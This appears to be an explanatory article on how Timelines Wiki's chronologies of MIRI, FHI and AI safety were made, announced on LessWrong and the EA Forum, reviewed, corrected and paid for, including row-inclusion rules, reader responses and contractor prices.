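# Timelines Wiki on LessWrong and the EA Forum: how its histories of AI safety organizations were announced, corrected and paid for

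## What is Timelines Wiki, and how is one of its histories made?

Timelines Wiki is a public website of chronologies that began in 2017. Its pages cover subjects as varied as Bitcoin, the Against Malaria Foundation and the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. Several deal with efforts to make artificial intelligence safe. One covers the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Another covers the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity, including AI, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. A third covers AI safety as a field.

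Issa Rice, who hosts the wiki, and Vipul Naik, who pays for much of the writing, have presented some of these histories on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in February 2009, is a forum about rationality, and much of its discussion is about AI. The EA Forum is for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

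### Who runs the wiki and who writes it

Rice is a researcher and programmer who also built AI Watch, a database of the people and organizations in AI safety. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, he says that he has written "only a small fraction" of the timelines and thinks that Sebastian Sanchez wrote most of them. But he lists the histories of MIRI, FHI and the AI safety field among his own work, along with one of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. He notes that others may have contributed to some of these.

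Naik pays contractors to research and write. He says on his website that he publishes the details of what he has paid for and keeps his own drafts, including those for the wiki, in a public repository. He also created the Donations List Website, a database of charitable giving that partly overlaps with the timelines.

A working list on Timelines Wiki, apparently Sanchez's, shows how a subject becomes a page. The writer proposes topics and asks Naik to put a cross beside any that do not interest him. Drafts come back with comments, which the writer ticks off once he has dealt with them. A commenter on the WikiLeaks timeline asked whether Thailand's government had really blocked the site twice in 2010, as two rows recorded, and the writer found that one of the dates was wrong. On the page for Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, a commenter pointed out that one row recorded the investor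 Peter Thiel joining but none recorded him leaving.

Neither Rice nor Naik gives a clear reason for the wiki's founding. Rice explains why he likes timelines, chiefly as a way to learn a subject piece by piece, but not why he set up a site for them. Naik comes closer in *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, where he writes that his experiment in paying people to write for Wikipedia "came to an abrupt end" in March 2017, after it caused controversy among Wikipedia's editors, and that some of the activity moved to the wiki that Rice manages. By then Rice had written a timeline of global health for Wikipedia with Naik's money, and Sanchez had written ones on malaria and cholera. The wiki may have been founded to continue this work, and the dates fit, since the MIRI page was in public circulation by July 2017. But that motive is an inference, because Naik describes only where the work went.

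### The parts of a page

Timelines Wiki runs on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, as Naik mentions in a review on the wiki's *Talk:Timeline of wikis* (2025). Its pages therefore have footnotes, a revision history and a talk page where editors leave reviews and suggestions. The rest of the layout is the wiki's own, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* uses every part of it.

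According to a notice at the top, the MIRI page offers "focused coverage" up to November 2021 and is likely to miss important events after that date. The page does have some rows from as late as June 2024.

The next section is experimental and lists sample questions, like the reading questions in a textbook. Readers can answer some of them from the page by following the instructions provided. For example, to find out which Singularity Summits (its annual conferences on the future of technology) MIRI hosted, a reader sorts the table by event type and looks at the conferences. The editors think readers cannot yet answer other questions from the page, such as when MIRI received its big donations, or whether it had "done more things" in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017.

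The big picture, which follows, is a short table that divides the history into periods. On the MIRI page it has eight rows. The periods overlap because some are the tenures of executive directors and others are phases of activity. For example, 2006–2012 is the era of the Singularity Summits, and 2013 marks a turn from public outreach to mathematical research. The last row gives Nate Soares's time as executive director as "2015–present". That is out of date by the page's own account, since a row further down the page has Malo Bourgon taking over as chief executive in April 2023 and Soares becoming president.

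The full timeline is the main table, with one dated event per row and columns for the year, the month and date, the event type and the details. On the MIRI page it has about 220 rows, starting with Yudkowsky's birth in 1979. The event types include publications, staff changes, workshops, finances and outside reviews. Timelines Wiki's *Detail construction for full timeline in timelines* sets out how to write the details. A row should use the present tense, with "would" for whatever came later. It should make sense to someone who has read no other row and followed no link, partly because readers can re-sort the table, which breaks any reference to "the previous row". It should introduce people by what they are known for and explain why the event mattered, including reasons that emerged only afterwards. It should also include enough references for a reader to check each concrete fact.

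The figures below the table cover public attention. They include yearly mentions of MIRI's name on Google Scholar, with 6 in 2012, 29 in 2013 and 138 in 2020. MIRI took that name only in January 2013, so a search for it will miss most of what scholars wrote about the organization before then.

The last part, about the page itself, credits Rice with the initial version and links to information on funding. It also notes that Rice prefers to write on his own computer and upload changes in bulk, so readers have to consult his separate record to follow the smaller edits. A list of what is missing follows, but nobody seems to remove items that have been dealt with. The list still includes a suggestion to add the large gift of XRP, a cryptocurrency, which already has a row under January 2014. It also still includes a question about who Tyler Emerson is, though the big picture has a period for his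 years as executive director.

### Which events get a row

A table on a subject such as malaria or Bitcoin could go on indefinitely, so timelines use inclusion criteria, which are stated or unstated rules for which events get a row. Each page can have its own criteria, but Timelines Wiki's *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines* gives the general reasoning.

One purpose of the inclusion criteria is to show readers what kind of history they are reading. A page on an industry that lists every organization's launch but no later changes is a history of newcomers, while one that lists only major events at organizations above a certain size is a history of the big players. Criteria also keep out clutter, such as staff arrivals or blog posts, which are easy to find and pile up quickly. What counts as clutter depends on the subject. Readers may learn a lot from a single grant by a foundation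 that rarely makes them, but very little from one by a foundation that makes hundreds.

Some information belongs elsewhere. Rice's site Org Watch tracks who joins and leaves organizations, so a timeline needs only the important personnel changes. The full timeline on the Bitcoin page once included the release history of Bitcoin's main software, but the editors moved it to a separate table, where it takes up less room. Written criteria also help keep a page consistent when it passes from one editor to another.

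The editors suggest considering whether to stop work on a timeline once it reaches about 300 rows, and they treat 500 as a soft upper limit. They base these numbers on how much a person can take in and on what browsers and the editing software handle comfortably. They recommend splitting a longer history into several pages. The MIRI table has about 220 rows.

The page for the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation has the clearest numerical criterion. As of August 30, 2022, an individual grant had to be worth at least $50 million to get a row.

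Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines* acknowledges that rules like these favor events that are easy to find and have definite dates. Writers mostly work by reading a source, adding the dated events in it and following its references to the next source, and nobody formally tests for what is missing. Readers therefore can't tell from the MIRI page in which years MIRI did more. Comparing pages by their number of rows is even less reliable, and can make the less prolific organization look more productive. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, had published only a handful of reports and articles, so its timeline has all the major ones. The Ludwig von Mises Institute had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles with no clear ranking among them, so its timeline included none of them in the first round of work.

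### Events the organization would leave out

The editors want a timeline to include rows that the subject "would never include about itself". The simplest record small firsts, such as the registration of a website or the start of a mailing list, which matter behind the scenes but are too minor for an official history. Others record the first time an organization mentioned a topic, perhaps years before it published anything formal. The editors also want rows about rivals and outside events. Blogs and mailing lists are a main source for these rows, more so than for official histories.

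A history assembled from an organization's own pages would also be less balanced, because it would repeat many of the organization's choices about what to quote. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has a page of quotations about itself. One comes from the book *Half the Sky*, which suggested that donors consult GiveWell. The wiki's editors learned from reviews of the book that it had also suggested Charity Navigator, which GiveWell has criticized and which has criticized ideas associated with GiveWell. The quotation was accurate, but on its own it made GiveWell look more unusual than it was at the time.

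Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* also asks for "prelude" rows about the time before the subject existed, and for some surprising rows that may strain the stated criteria. For MIRI, it treats Yudkowsky's life and intellectual development before 2000 as useful background, but warns against hagiography. A surprising row has to give the reader some insight, or it just breaks the rules. This leaves a lot to the writer's taste, which makes it harder to keep editors consistent with one another, as the wiki also aims to do.

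The MIRI table has many rows of this kind. One is for a theft of $118,803, with footnotes citing MIRI's tax return, comments on LessWrong and the police column of a local paper. Others are for Holden Karnofsky's May 2012 essay explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI, and for Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Zendegi*, which has a character partly inspired by Yudkowsky. The timeline's own public circulation on July 14, 2017 also has a row, under "Outside review".

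### One row: a grant of $500,000

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000. The row on Timelines Wiki, with the details slightly abridged, looks like this:

| Year | Month and date | Event type | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | August | Financial | Open Philanthropy awards MIRI a grant worth $500,000. Its write-up mentions "strong reservations" about the research it reviewed, but calls the sum "appropriate for multiple reasons". |

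A footnote gives the source. The MIRI page has no inclusion criteria of its own, so whether this row belongs there depends on the general rule in the wiki's advice to writers. Under that rule, an organization's timeline should list a donation only if it is big enough to affect the organization meaningfully or is significant in some other way, such as for the commentary that came with it or its effect on other donations.

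The grant meets the size criterion. It was more than four-fifths of the $601,120 that MIRI later raised from more than 259 donors in its fundraiser at the end of 2019. It would fall far short of the threshold on the Gates Foundation page, which is a hundred times higher, but that threshold suits a funder that makes much larger grants.

The commentary is a second reason to include the 2016 row. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI half a million dollars while doubting its work, which shows something about how outsiders saw MIRI, and MIRI would have had little reason to stress this in a history of its own. The grant also makes the next one easier to understand. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, citing among its reasons a machine learning researcher's very positive review of one of MIRI's papers. Together, the two rows show the funder's opinion shifting in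 a little over a year. However, the 2016 row doesn't mention the later grant or explain the "multiple reasons", so it falls somewhat short of the wiki's standard that a row should stand on its own.

An ordinary gift meets none of these tests. In the 2018 fundraiser, 348 donors gave $951,817, or about $2,700 each on average. The timeline has a row for the fundraiser but not for the typical donor. The Donations List Website covers individual gifts instead, and aims to list as many as it can.

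Whether a grant gets a row on the MIRI page does not depend on size alone. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism to individuals and small projects, many of them in AI safety, announced $50,000 for MIRI. According to its row, Oliver Habryka, the main investigator, explained his reasoning in detail, including his view of MIRI's funding gaps. A row for December 2016 is harder to defend. It records $32,000 from Open Philanthropy to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that the page includes in MIRI's history, but it has no commentary and does not show what the money changed. The sum may have mattered to such a small project. Without criteria specific to the MIRI page, though, a reader cannot tell whether the editor included the grant for that reason or just because the figure was available.

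## What did they post, and what did readers say?

Between 2017 and 2021 Rice announced three timelines on LessWrong. Naik announced a fourth on the EA Forum, about the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Readers of both forums vote posts up or down, and a post's net score is called its karma.

| Date | Forum | Author | Timeline | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
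| 15 July 2017 | LessWrong | Rice | MIRI | 9 | 0 |
| 18 March 2018 | LessWrong | Rice | FHI | 11 | 0 |
| 7 February 2021 | LessWrong | Rice | AI safety | 73 | 6 |
| November 2022 or later | EA Forum | Naik | FTX collapse | 42 | 2 |

The MIRI and FHI posts were just titles linked to the wiki, with no request for feedback. Nobody commented on either. The MIRI timeline dates its own public circulation to the day before the post, so some people may have seen the page elsewhere first.

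Neither Rice nor Naik seems to have announced the MIRI, FHI or AI safety timelines on the EA Forum. But the forum's wiki entry on MIRI cites the MIRI timeline as a reference, credited at first to Rice alone and later to "Rice et al."

### The AI safety timeline

In the fuller 2021 post, Rice explained that he had written the AI safety timeline in 2017 and that Naik had made most of the updates since. He copied in a table with a short paragraph for each year from 2013 to 2020, so readers could learn something without leaving LessWrong. The paragraphs deal mostly with new organizations, money and publications. The 2017 paragraph, for example, connects rising cryptocurrency prices with a number of donations to MIRI, and the 2019 paragraph mentions the discussion of disclosure norms after OpenAI initially held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

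Rice ended by asking for thoughts on the timeline, such as events to add or remove and mistakes to correct. He also asked how useful people found it, or how useful it could become with more work.

Most of the six comments dealt with one reader's misunderstanding. The reader called the effort commendable but wondered why it started in 2013, since the earlier history was arguably more interesting. They wanted more on the early speculations of Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good, mathematicians who wrote about intelligent machines decades before the field existed, and on the years up to the founding of MIRI. One reply linked to the full timeline, which goes back much further. In another, an editor explained that the yearly summary began in 2013 because that was roughly when enough started happening each year, and said the editors might extend it a little further back. The reader apologized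 for a "drive-by comment" and admitted to not having clicked the link.

The full table on Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* begins with the story of the Golem of Chełm, from around 1630 to 1650, and has rows for everything the reader named. The rows for von Neumann, Turing and the founding of MIRI cite web pages that the editors retrieved in 2017 or 2019, so they were probably there when Rice posted. Good's row cites a copy of his paper retrieved in August 2022, so somebody added or reworked that row after the exchange, though nothing shows that the comment prompted the edit. The yearly summary still starts in 2013. Its paragraphs for 2013 to 2020 have the same wording as in the post, and the editors have added three more, for 2021 to 2023.

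Another reader thanked Rice and wished for a similar timeline of near-term safety engineering and "assured autonomy", the work of making systems such as self-driving cars dependable. The reader joked that the two timelines together would have covered a good part of a paper they were writing.

This comes closest to answering Rice's question about usefulness. It suggests a specific use, as background for someone writing about the field, but it comes from one person, who also needed a timeline that Rice had not written. Rice's request for corrections led to the exchange about 2013, which revealed no error.

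Of the twenty posts by Rice on LessWrong between September 2019 and May 2024, some of them with co-authors, only two have more karma than this one, but eleven have more comments. Naik evidently thought the yearly summary worth copying, since he suggested one for the MIRI page in two reviews from late 2024 on Timelines Wiki's *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

At least one person had also read the AI safety timeline long before Rice announced it on LessWrong. In December 2017, Evan Sandhoefner tweeted a screenshot of the part up to 2002, which then made up a fifth of the timeline, to emphasize that progress on AI safety was accelerating. His tweet is the only entry in the page's list of outside mentions.

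### The FTX timeline

Naik's post on the EA Forum briefly introduced the FTX timeline, linked to the wiki and invited readers' thoughts. Naik said that Sanchez was doing the work and that he himself was paying for it and giving some direction. He said the page still needed proofreading and fact-checking, and he referred readers to its list of missing items. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of FTX collapse* has a notice about a possible conflict of interest, because money that probably came from FTX's foundation had paid for other work on the wiki.

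An anonymous reader left one of the two comments, and the other was a reply, presumably from Naik. Judging by the reply, the reader had brought up Luna, a cryptocurrency that crashed in May 2022, six months before FTX. Sanchez added a row about Luna, which became the first in the timeline. According to the reply, a planned timeline of FTX as a company might cover Luna in more detail. The added row is the clearest case on either forum of a reader's comment changing a timeline that Rice or Naik had announced.

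FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and EA Forum users discussed the company's collapse at length. The timeline Naik showed the forum's readers drew on much of that discussion. According to Timelines Wiki's *Talk:Timeline of FTX collapse*, the editors worked through about two dozen forum posts, including the first on returning grants and the first on new sources of money for people whose FTX funding had disappeared.

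The talk page also logs where the editors promoted the timeline. On 8 December 2022 they shared it in four Facebook groups about cryptocurrency. The log lists no replies. In August 2024 Naik added the timeline to the reading list on the EA Forum's *FTX collapse* topic page.

### Gwern's advice on another timeline

The most detailed advice came in a thread that Rice did not start. In September 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director of the Singularity Institute later that year, posted a timeline under the name lukeprog (2011). *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* listed every publication he knew of by Shulman, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, noticed that a 2010 paper on brain emulation was missing, and Muehlhauser added it. The list now has eight papers, two of them marked as forthcoming.

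Almost six years later, Rice commented under the list with a link to his own longer timeline. Judging by the order of his early posts and comments, he did this shortly before his MIRI post of July 2017. His timeline also covered blog posts and conversations, and he explained how to sort the table to see only the formal papers. The comment has 11 points, two more than the MIRI post.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for long research essays, replied that word counts, a quick quality rating and a summary of each item would all be useful. Rice said he could add word counts. He was less sure about ratings, which he took to mean readers' votes. Shulman had published on LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Overcoming Bias, which had incompatible scoring systems, so Rice thought putting all the scores in one column might confuse people. He thought comparing items within each site might still be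 interesting. He said summaries would take the most time, and many of Shulman's posts already had them at the top.

Gwern had meant a personal judgment, since the items were "not all equally careful, high quality, or important". Gwern said Rice could copy Shulman's own summaries where they existed and write the rest, and also found the formatting of the titles odd.

The thread ends without Rice saying whether he would add ratings or summaries, and it is unclear whether he ever added the word counts.

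Gwern's point about ratings applies to most timelines. When a passing remark and a major paper each get one row, a newcomer cannot see which to read first. But a rating would add the compiler's opinion to a table of checkable facts, and Shulman or his readers might well dispute that opinion. Summaries would avoid that problem but would take much more work.

Rice recalls in his portfolio that he used another of his existing timelines, along with some internet searches, to answer a question about the history of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). This may have been the question Evan Gaensbauer asked on LessWrong in May 2019, about whether CFAR was always meant to be separate from MIRI.

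### Why did some posts get comments and others none?

The format probably affected how much readers responded. The 2021 post included a yearly summary that they could react to immediately, and the person who asked about 2013 had evidently read only that. When a post is just a link, readers have to leave the forum, read a long table and come back to comment.

But other links from the same period did get comments. A link to Daniel Dewey's views on MIRI's research, posted on 9 July 2017, has 15 points and five comments in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, LessWrong's index of posts about the institute. Three other LessWrong posts from 15 and 16 July received 9 to 22 points and 4 to 24 comments. A link to *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, posted the same day as the FHI timeline, has 12 points and two comments on LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)* page. The karma of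 Rice's two links was therefore low but fairly ordinary, while getting no comments at all was less ordinary.

Posts about MIRI's past could start long discussions, so the subject alone does not explain the silence either. In 2011 Brandon Reinhart's examination of the Singularity Institute drew 208 comments, and Kaj Sotala's comparison of its recent achievements with FHI's drew 62. The MIRI page on Timelines Wiki cites Reinhart's post in nine places, so some of the same material had already interested LessWrong's readers. Readers of those two posts could argue about how well the institute was doing. A timeline mostly leaves such judgments to its readers, and they may have had little to add unless they spotted a mistake.

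Karma scores had also risen by 2021. MIRI's fundraising post of 7 December 2017 has 27 points, while its update of December 2020 has 77. An annual review of AI safety organizations by a LessWrong user called Larks has 41 points for 2017 and 130 for 2019. If scores roughly tripled, the MIRI and FHI links would have received about 30 points each in 2021, still less than half of what the AI safety timeline got. This adjustment is crude and based on a few posts, but it suggests that the rise in scores explains only part of the difference. It is also little help in comparing comments, since MIRI's 2020 update, which was itself a link, received none despite its 77 points.

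Asking for feedback may have helped draw comments, since both of the announcements that got any had asked for it. However, Gwern gave detailed advice that Rice had not requested. Eight of the questions Rice posted on LessWrong between 2019 and 2024 received anywhere from 2 to 50 comments.

Four announcements are too few to tell these explanations apart. Between 2018 and 2021, Rice changed the format, moved from covering a single organization to covering a whole field, and began asking for feedback, while scores on LessWrong rose. The AI safety timeline had also been in progress for more than three years by then. Naik's post covered a recent scandal and addressed readers on a different forum.

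People may also have read the timelines closely without commenting. In April 2020, Anna Salamon (2020), of CFAR, emailed Naik a correction to the CFAR timeline.

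## Did the organizations respond, and who corrects the timelines?

Neither MIRI nor FHI seems to have replied publicly to its timeline. The LessWrong posts announcing the two pages drew no comments, and only Naik has written on the talk page for the MIRI timeline. The history on MIRI's website does not mention the wiki. The EA Forum's editors wrote the forum entry that cites the MIRI timeline.

Staff may have read the pages and found nothing worth correcting, or they may never have seen them, so this silence doesn't show approval or neglect. FHI had six years to reply, from the LessWrong post of March 2018 until the institute closed in April 2024.

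Amy Willey Labenz, a former officer of MIRI, did help. Four rows of the MIRI page on Timelines Wiki cite a personal communication from her dated 27 May 2022. They record her internship in September 2009, her move to chief operating officer in April 2010 and her departure around the end of 2012. They also credit her with uncovering the theft of MIRI's money while she was an intern. The tax return cited for the discovery gives the month but doesn't name who made it. Labenz had left MIRI almost ten years before she sent the message, so it was hardly an official response, and the page does not show who contacted whom. Like Anna Salamon's email about the CFAR timeline, the message was sent privately, not posted on a forum.

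### How Naik reviews a page

Most corrections on the talk pages come from Naik. In February 2024 he reviewed a timeline of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant. His review, in *Talk:Timeline of Microsoft Copilot* (2024), links to the version he read and includes general comments, comments on individual lines, and a comparison with outside sources such as Wikipedia. He asked whether the page should take the product's new name and pointed out two rows about malware, three days apart, that seemed to describe the same thing. Both points are now marked with a tick, and the page has the new name.

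These reviews are also part of how Naik pays his writers. In July 2024 he told the writer of the Delhi Metro timeline that none of his remaining suggestions was "a blocker" and that he was happy to settle the pay with or without further changes (*Talk:Timeline of Delhi Metro*, 2024). He did ask for inclusion criteria, and that request is marked with a tick.

The person who commissions a timeline is therefore often its main critic. Naik knows the wiki's standards well, but he can spot a repeated row more easily than a false one, because finding a false one requires checking the source or remembering the event. He does have some connection to MIRI. The page's list of missing items quotes him on work he once did with Luke Muehlhauser, which he believed MIRI "would no longer" sponsor because its research agenda had narrowed.

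### The two reviews of the MIRI timeline

Naik reviewed the MIRI page on 30 September and 8 December 2024, both times after an editor named Hith had updated it. Fifteen rows cite web pages retrieved between 2 and 10 September, so Hith probably added those rows. All but one cover 2022 to 2024.

Naik made five requests in his September review on Timelines Wiki. He wanted the editors to add a December 2022 row, already in the AI safety timeline, about MIRI researchers' views on AI companies' safety plans. He also wanted them to divide the last period of the big picture, since Nate Soares was no longer executive director. He repeated neither request in December, so Hith had probably dealt with both, and the entry giving Soares's tenure as "2015–present" may be gone. Naik listed the other three as still open: a summary by year, written inclusion criteria, and some way to show whether MIRI had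 lost influence.

Naik's December review covered the whole page and was more critical. He found that the periods in the big picture overlapped too much to be helpful. In the September version, 2009 falls into four of the eight periods. He proposed two tables. One would have a row for each leader, describing the organization's state when that leader took over and when they left. The other would cover changes that did not coincide with a change of leader, such as the growth of the rationalist community around LessWrong.

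He also thought some rows highlighted the wrong thing. The row for a February 2011 conversation between MIRI and Holden Karnofsky is mostly about a planned "Persistent Problems Group", which was to assemble experts on subjects such as nutrition. Naik found the plan interesting but not central, and suspected the editor chose it because it came first in MIRI's answer.

Naik thought too many rows left out how an initiative turned out. One example is the Visible Thoughts Project. In November 2021 MIRI offered $200,000 for a collection of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, which it hoped would help make language models easier to understand, and another $1 million to make the collection ten times larger. The page has three rows for this offer, under November 2021, December 2021 and April 2022, but the end of the project in May 2024 appears only in a separate row much further down.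 Naik asked for an extra sentence about the outcome even where a later row covers it.

MIRI's possible move out of the San Francisco Bay Area has the same problem. In the last row on the subject, from July 2021, MIRI decides to stay for the time being and to be more flexible about remote work. Naik had the impression that MIRI had since closed its offices and gone remote, but he did not know of good public evidence. MIRI still describes itself on its website as based in Berkeley.

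Naik complained that many rows were "LLM-y", meaning like the output of a large language model such as ChatGPT, and he disliked their "triumphalist PR tone". He did not say that Hith had used a language model. The older rows are plainer. The 2003 row on MIRI's programming language records only that the project "is officially canceled". A May 2024 row about comments that MIRI sent to government bodies and the United Nations ends with praise for MIRI's "proactive engagement".

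Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* has similar phrases, such as one saying that a 2007 workshop reinforced FHI's "position as a leader in existential risk research". The page does have the written criteria that Naik wanted for MIRI. For example, it aims to include every donation over about $10,000 and every website associated with FHI. It leaves out policy advice because there was too much of it to tell which instances mattered. Despite these criteria, as of April 2026 the "big picture" summary at the top of the page skipped 2016 to 2020 and still described Nick Bostrom as FHI's "so far only" director, two years after the institute closed.

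Naik thought Hith might not have time for everything and that he or someone else might finish the work. As of April 2026, none of his points on the MIRI talk page had a tick and there was no later review, so it is unclear whether anyone has acted on the December points.

Several dates are wrong, and neither review mentions them. A row for June 2024 cites a forum post that its footnote dates to May 2023. Another row gives April 2023 as the date Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive, but in the announcement it cites, MIRI wrote that it had tried out the new leadership from February and made it official in June. A MIRI employee could easily have corrected this. Naik might have caught it too, but his comments on the MIRI page don't include a line-by-line check, as his comments on the Copilot page do.

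### Has MIRI's influence declined?

One point Naik repeated in December was that MIRI's "clout and significance" in the discussion of AI safety seemed to him to have declined over time, and that the timeline did not convey this. Fixing that would take more than a few new rows. He added that he might be mistaken, and asked how the timeline could convince him of that if he was.

A list of dated events is badly suited to this question. An organization's influence depends on how much other organizations are doing, and the MIRI table has few rows about them. A workshop held when hardly anyone else worked on AI safety gets the same kind of row as one held when the field was crowded. Much of a decline also has no date to record, as when researchers cite an organization's papers less or stop asking for its opinion. The number of rows is no guide either, because the editors' focused coverage ends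 in November 2021.

The page's figures for public attention help a little. Mentions of MIRI on Google Scholar rose quickly until 2017 and then roughly leveled off. If academic writing about AI safety was growing quickly after 2017, MIRI's share of it fell. But the page has no figures for the field as a whole, and the table stops in 2020.

The financial rows show a decline in small donations but not in total funding. MIRI's year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017 but less than a quarter of that in 2019. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy granted it $7.7 million over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then. In May 2021, MIRI announced an anonymous gift of cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million.

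To remedy this, Naik proposed a table of how Larks's annual reviews had described or placed MIRI. The reviews survey the year's research and compare the organizations as places to donate. They would add regular judgments of MIRI against its peers by the same person, which the full timeline lacks.

Naik pointed out that the reviews cover only 2015 to 2021. They end before ChatGPT and before MIRI changed its strategy, so they could not show how its standing changed afterwards. Reviews written after November 2018 would also be hard to interpret, because MIRI announced that month that it would keep most of its research private by default. MIRI later listed this policy among the possible reasons for its weak 2019 fundraiser, because donors found the work harder to evaluate. Larks presumably had the same difficulty, so a lower placing might reflect secrecy as much as lost influence. Naik asked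 for other ideas, but nobody has answered him on the talk page.

The answer probably also depends on whose opinion counts, since MIRI may have lost standing among researchers while gaining it with the public. The MIRI page has rows for a podcast interview that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in February 2023 and for his article in *Time* the following month, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. A critical reply to the interview drew more than 200 comments on LessWrong, and the article drew more than 250. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was a *New York Times* bestseller by the time MIRI (2025) was seeking $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. Naik wrote his reviews before the book came out, and he was asking about the conversation within AI safety, so the book does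 not prove him wrong. But a table based on Larks's reviews would not show MIRI's standing with the public.

### MIRI's change of course in 2023

Naik's first point in December was that readers could not tell from the page why MIRI changed its focus around 2023. He thought ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had a lot to do with it. The AI safety timeline on Timelines Wiki already describes a period in which ChatGPT sets off a race between AI companies and more people call for a pause or an end to AI development, but nobody had added this explanation to the MIRI page.

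MIRI's own account supports Naik's reading. In the history on its website, MIRI credits ChatGPT with starting a much wider discussion of extinction risk in 2023 and says it shifted much of its own focus that year to communicating with a broad audience.

Bourgon explained the reasons more fully in MIRI's strategy update of January 2024. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it considered the line of research it had started in 2017 largely a failure. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it had expected. It therefore put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. The update included a dissent from a staff member who thought research was still what MIRI did best and that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on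 it.

The row for this update in the September 2024 version of the timeline gets the main point wrong. It describes MIRI as emphasizing "a shift towards more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation", and omits the new priority on policy and the reasons for it. The date is also uncertain, because the row gives 14 January and the footnote 14 May. The big picture in the same version places MIRI in a period of less public outreach and more mathematics that runs from 2013 to the "present". Only a row for 29 May 2024, on MIRI's communications strategy, describes the organization as trying to persuade the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI. A reader who trusted all three entries would conclude that MIRI had recommitted to theory in January and reversed course by May.

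This promotional row has problems of both tone and substance, although Naik had judged that the problem with such rows was mostly tone. Its remarks about transparency, collaboration and "adaptive strategies" would fit almost any organization's plan, which may be why neither review caught the error.

MIRI's own account of this turning point is more accurate and explains motives much better. It is also franker than one might expect of an official history. MIRI says on its website that it set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and that its later efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

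The timeline is more useful on money and management. The history on MIRI's website leaves out the 2009 theft, GiveWell's 2012 decision not to recommend MIRI, and the disappointing 2019 fundraiser. It also doesn't name any of the three people who led MIRI between 2004 and Soares's appointment in 2015. One of them was Muehlhauser, who turned the organization around, according to the timeline.

FHI also has an insider history, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg drew on the recollections of others who had worked there, but he warned that the history was his own perspective and would be neither unbiased nor complete. A reader could use the FHI timeline to check his dates and look for omissions.

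## Is this kind of history worth paying for?

The timelines about AI safety were cheap to make. Vipul Naik paid Issa Rice $250 for the first version of the MIRI timeline in July 2017, and the FHI timeline cost $300 in March 2018. These figures come from Naik's public ledger of Rice's contract work, which runs from 2015 to June 2025 and includes a few jobs for other people. The timelines' benefits are much harder to measure, and there has been little public debate about them.

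### What each page cost

Rice has earned $2,598 for creating 22 timelines, an average of about $118. The ledger usually links to the exact version of the page that the payment covered, and often gives its number of rows. The pages closest to AI safety cost the following:

| Timeline | Paid | Price | Rows | Price per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | July 2017 | $250 | not given | |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | July 2017 | $50 | not given | |
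| AI safety | October 2017 | $170 | 83 | $2.05 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | February 2018 | $50 | 19 | $2.63 |
| FHI | March 2018 | $300 | 150 | $2.00 |
| OpenAI | May 2018 | $100 | 37 | $2.70 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | May 2018 | $30 | 11 | $2.73 |
| Effective altruism | June 2022 | $210 | 75 | $2.80 |

Naik paid for all of these except the FHI page. Alex Flint paid for that one, and it is the only job Rice did for him.

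The MIRI page probably cost about the same per row as the FHI page. The FHI page was 91,994 bytes long, or about 613 bytes per row. The first version of the MIRI page was 74,234 bytes long, so if its rows were about as long, it had about 121 of them, which cost $2.07 each.

Most of these were fixed prices for a page. Naik does not explain how he and Rice settled on most of them, but two later entries give the terms. For a timeline of private foundations, the plan was $90 for 60 rows. Rice lost interest after 15 rows and received $18. For the effective altruism timeline, he earned $60 plus $7.50 an hour, with a limit of 32 hours. He also lost interest and stopped after 20 hours.

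The effective altruism page took about 16 minutes per row. At that speed, the 150 rows of the FHI page would have taken 40 hours, and Rice would have earned $7.50 an hour.

Rice also earned $54.41 for three updates to the MIRI page, which brings the page's total to $304.41. The smallest update, in June 2022, took 33 minutes and cost $2.41. It added "new information received" about past events, probably from Amy Willey Labenz, the former MIRI officer who had written to the editors less than three weeks earlier.

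### What the prices leave out

Naik also paid Rice a stipend, which was $1,500 in all but one month from March 2017 to April 2018. That period covers the MIRI, AI safety and FHI pages. According to the ledger's entry for a timeline of electricity, the stipend covered some of the reading behind that page, so the page prices understate the cost.

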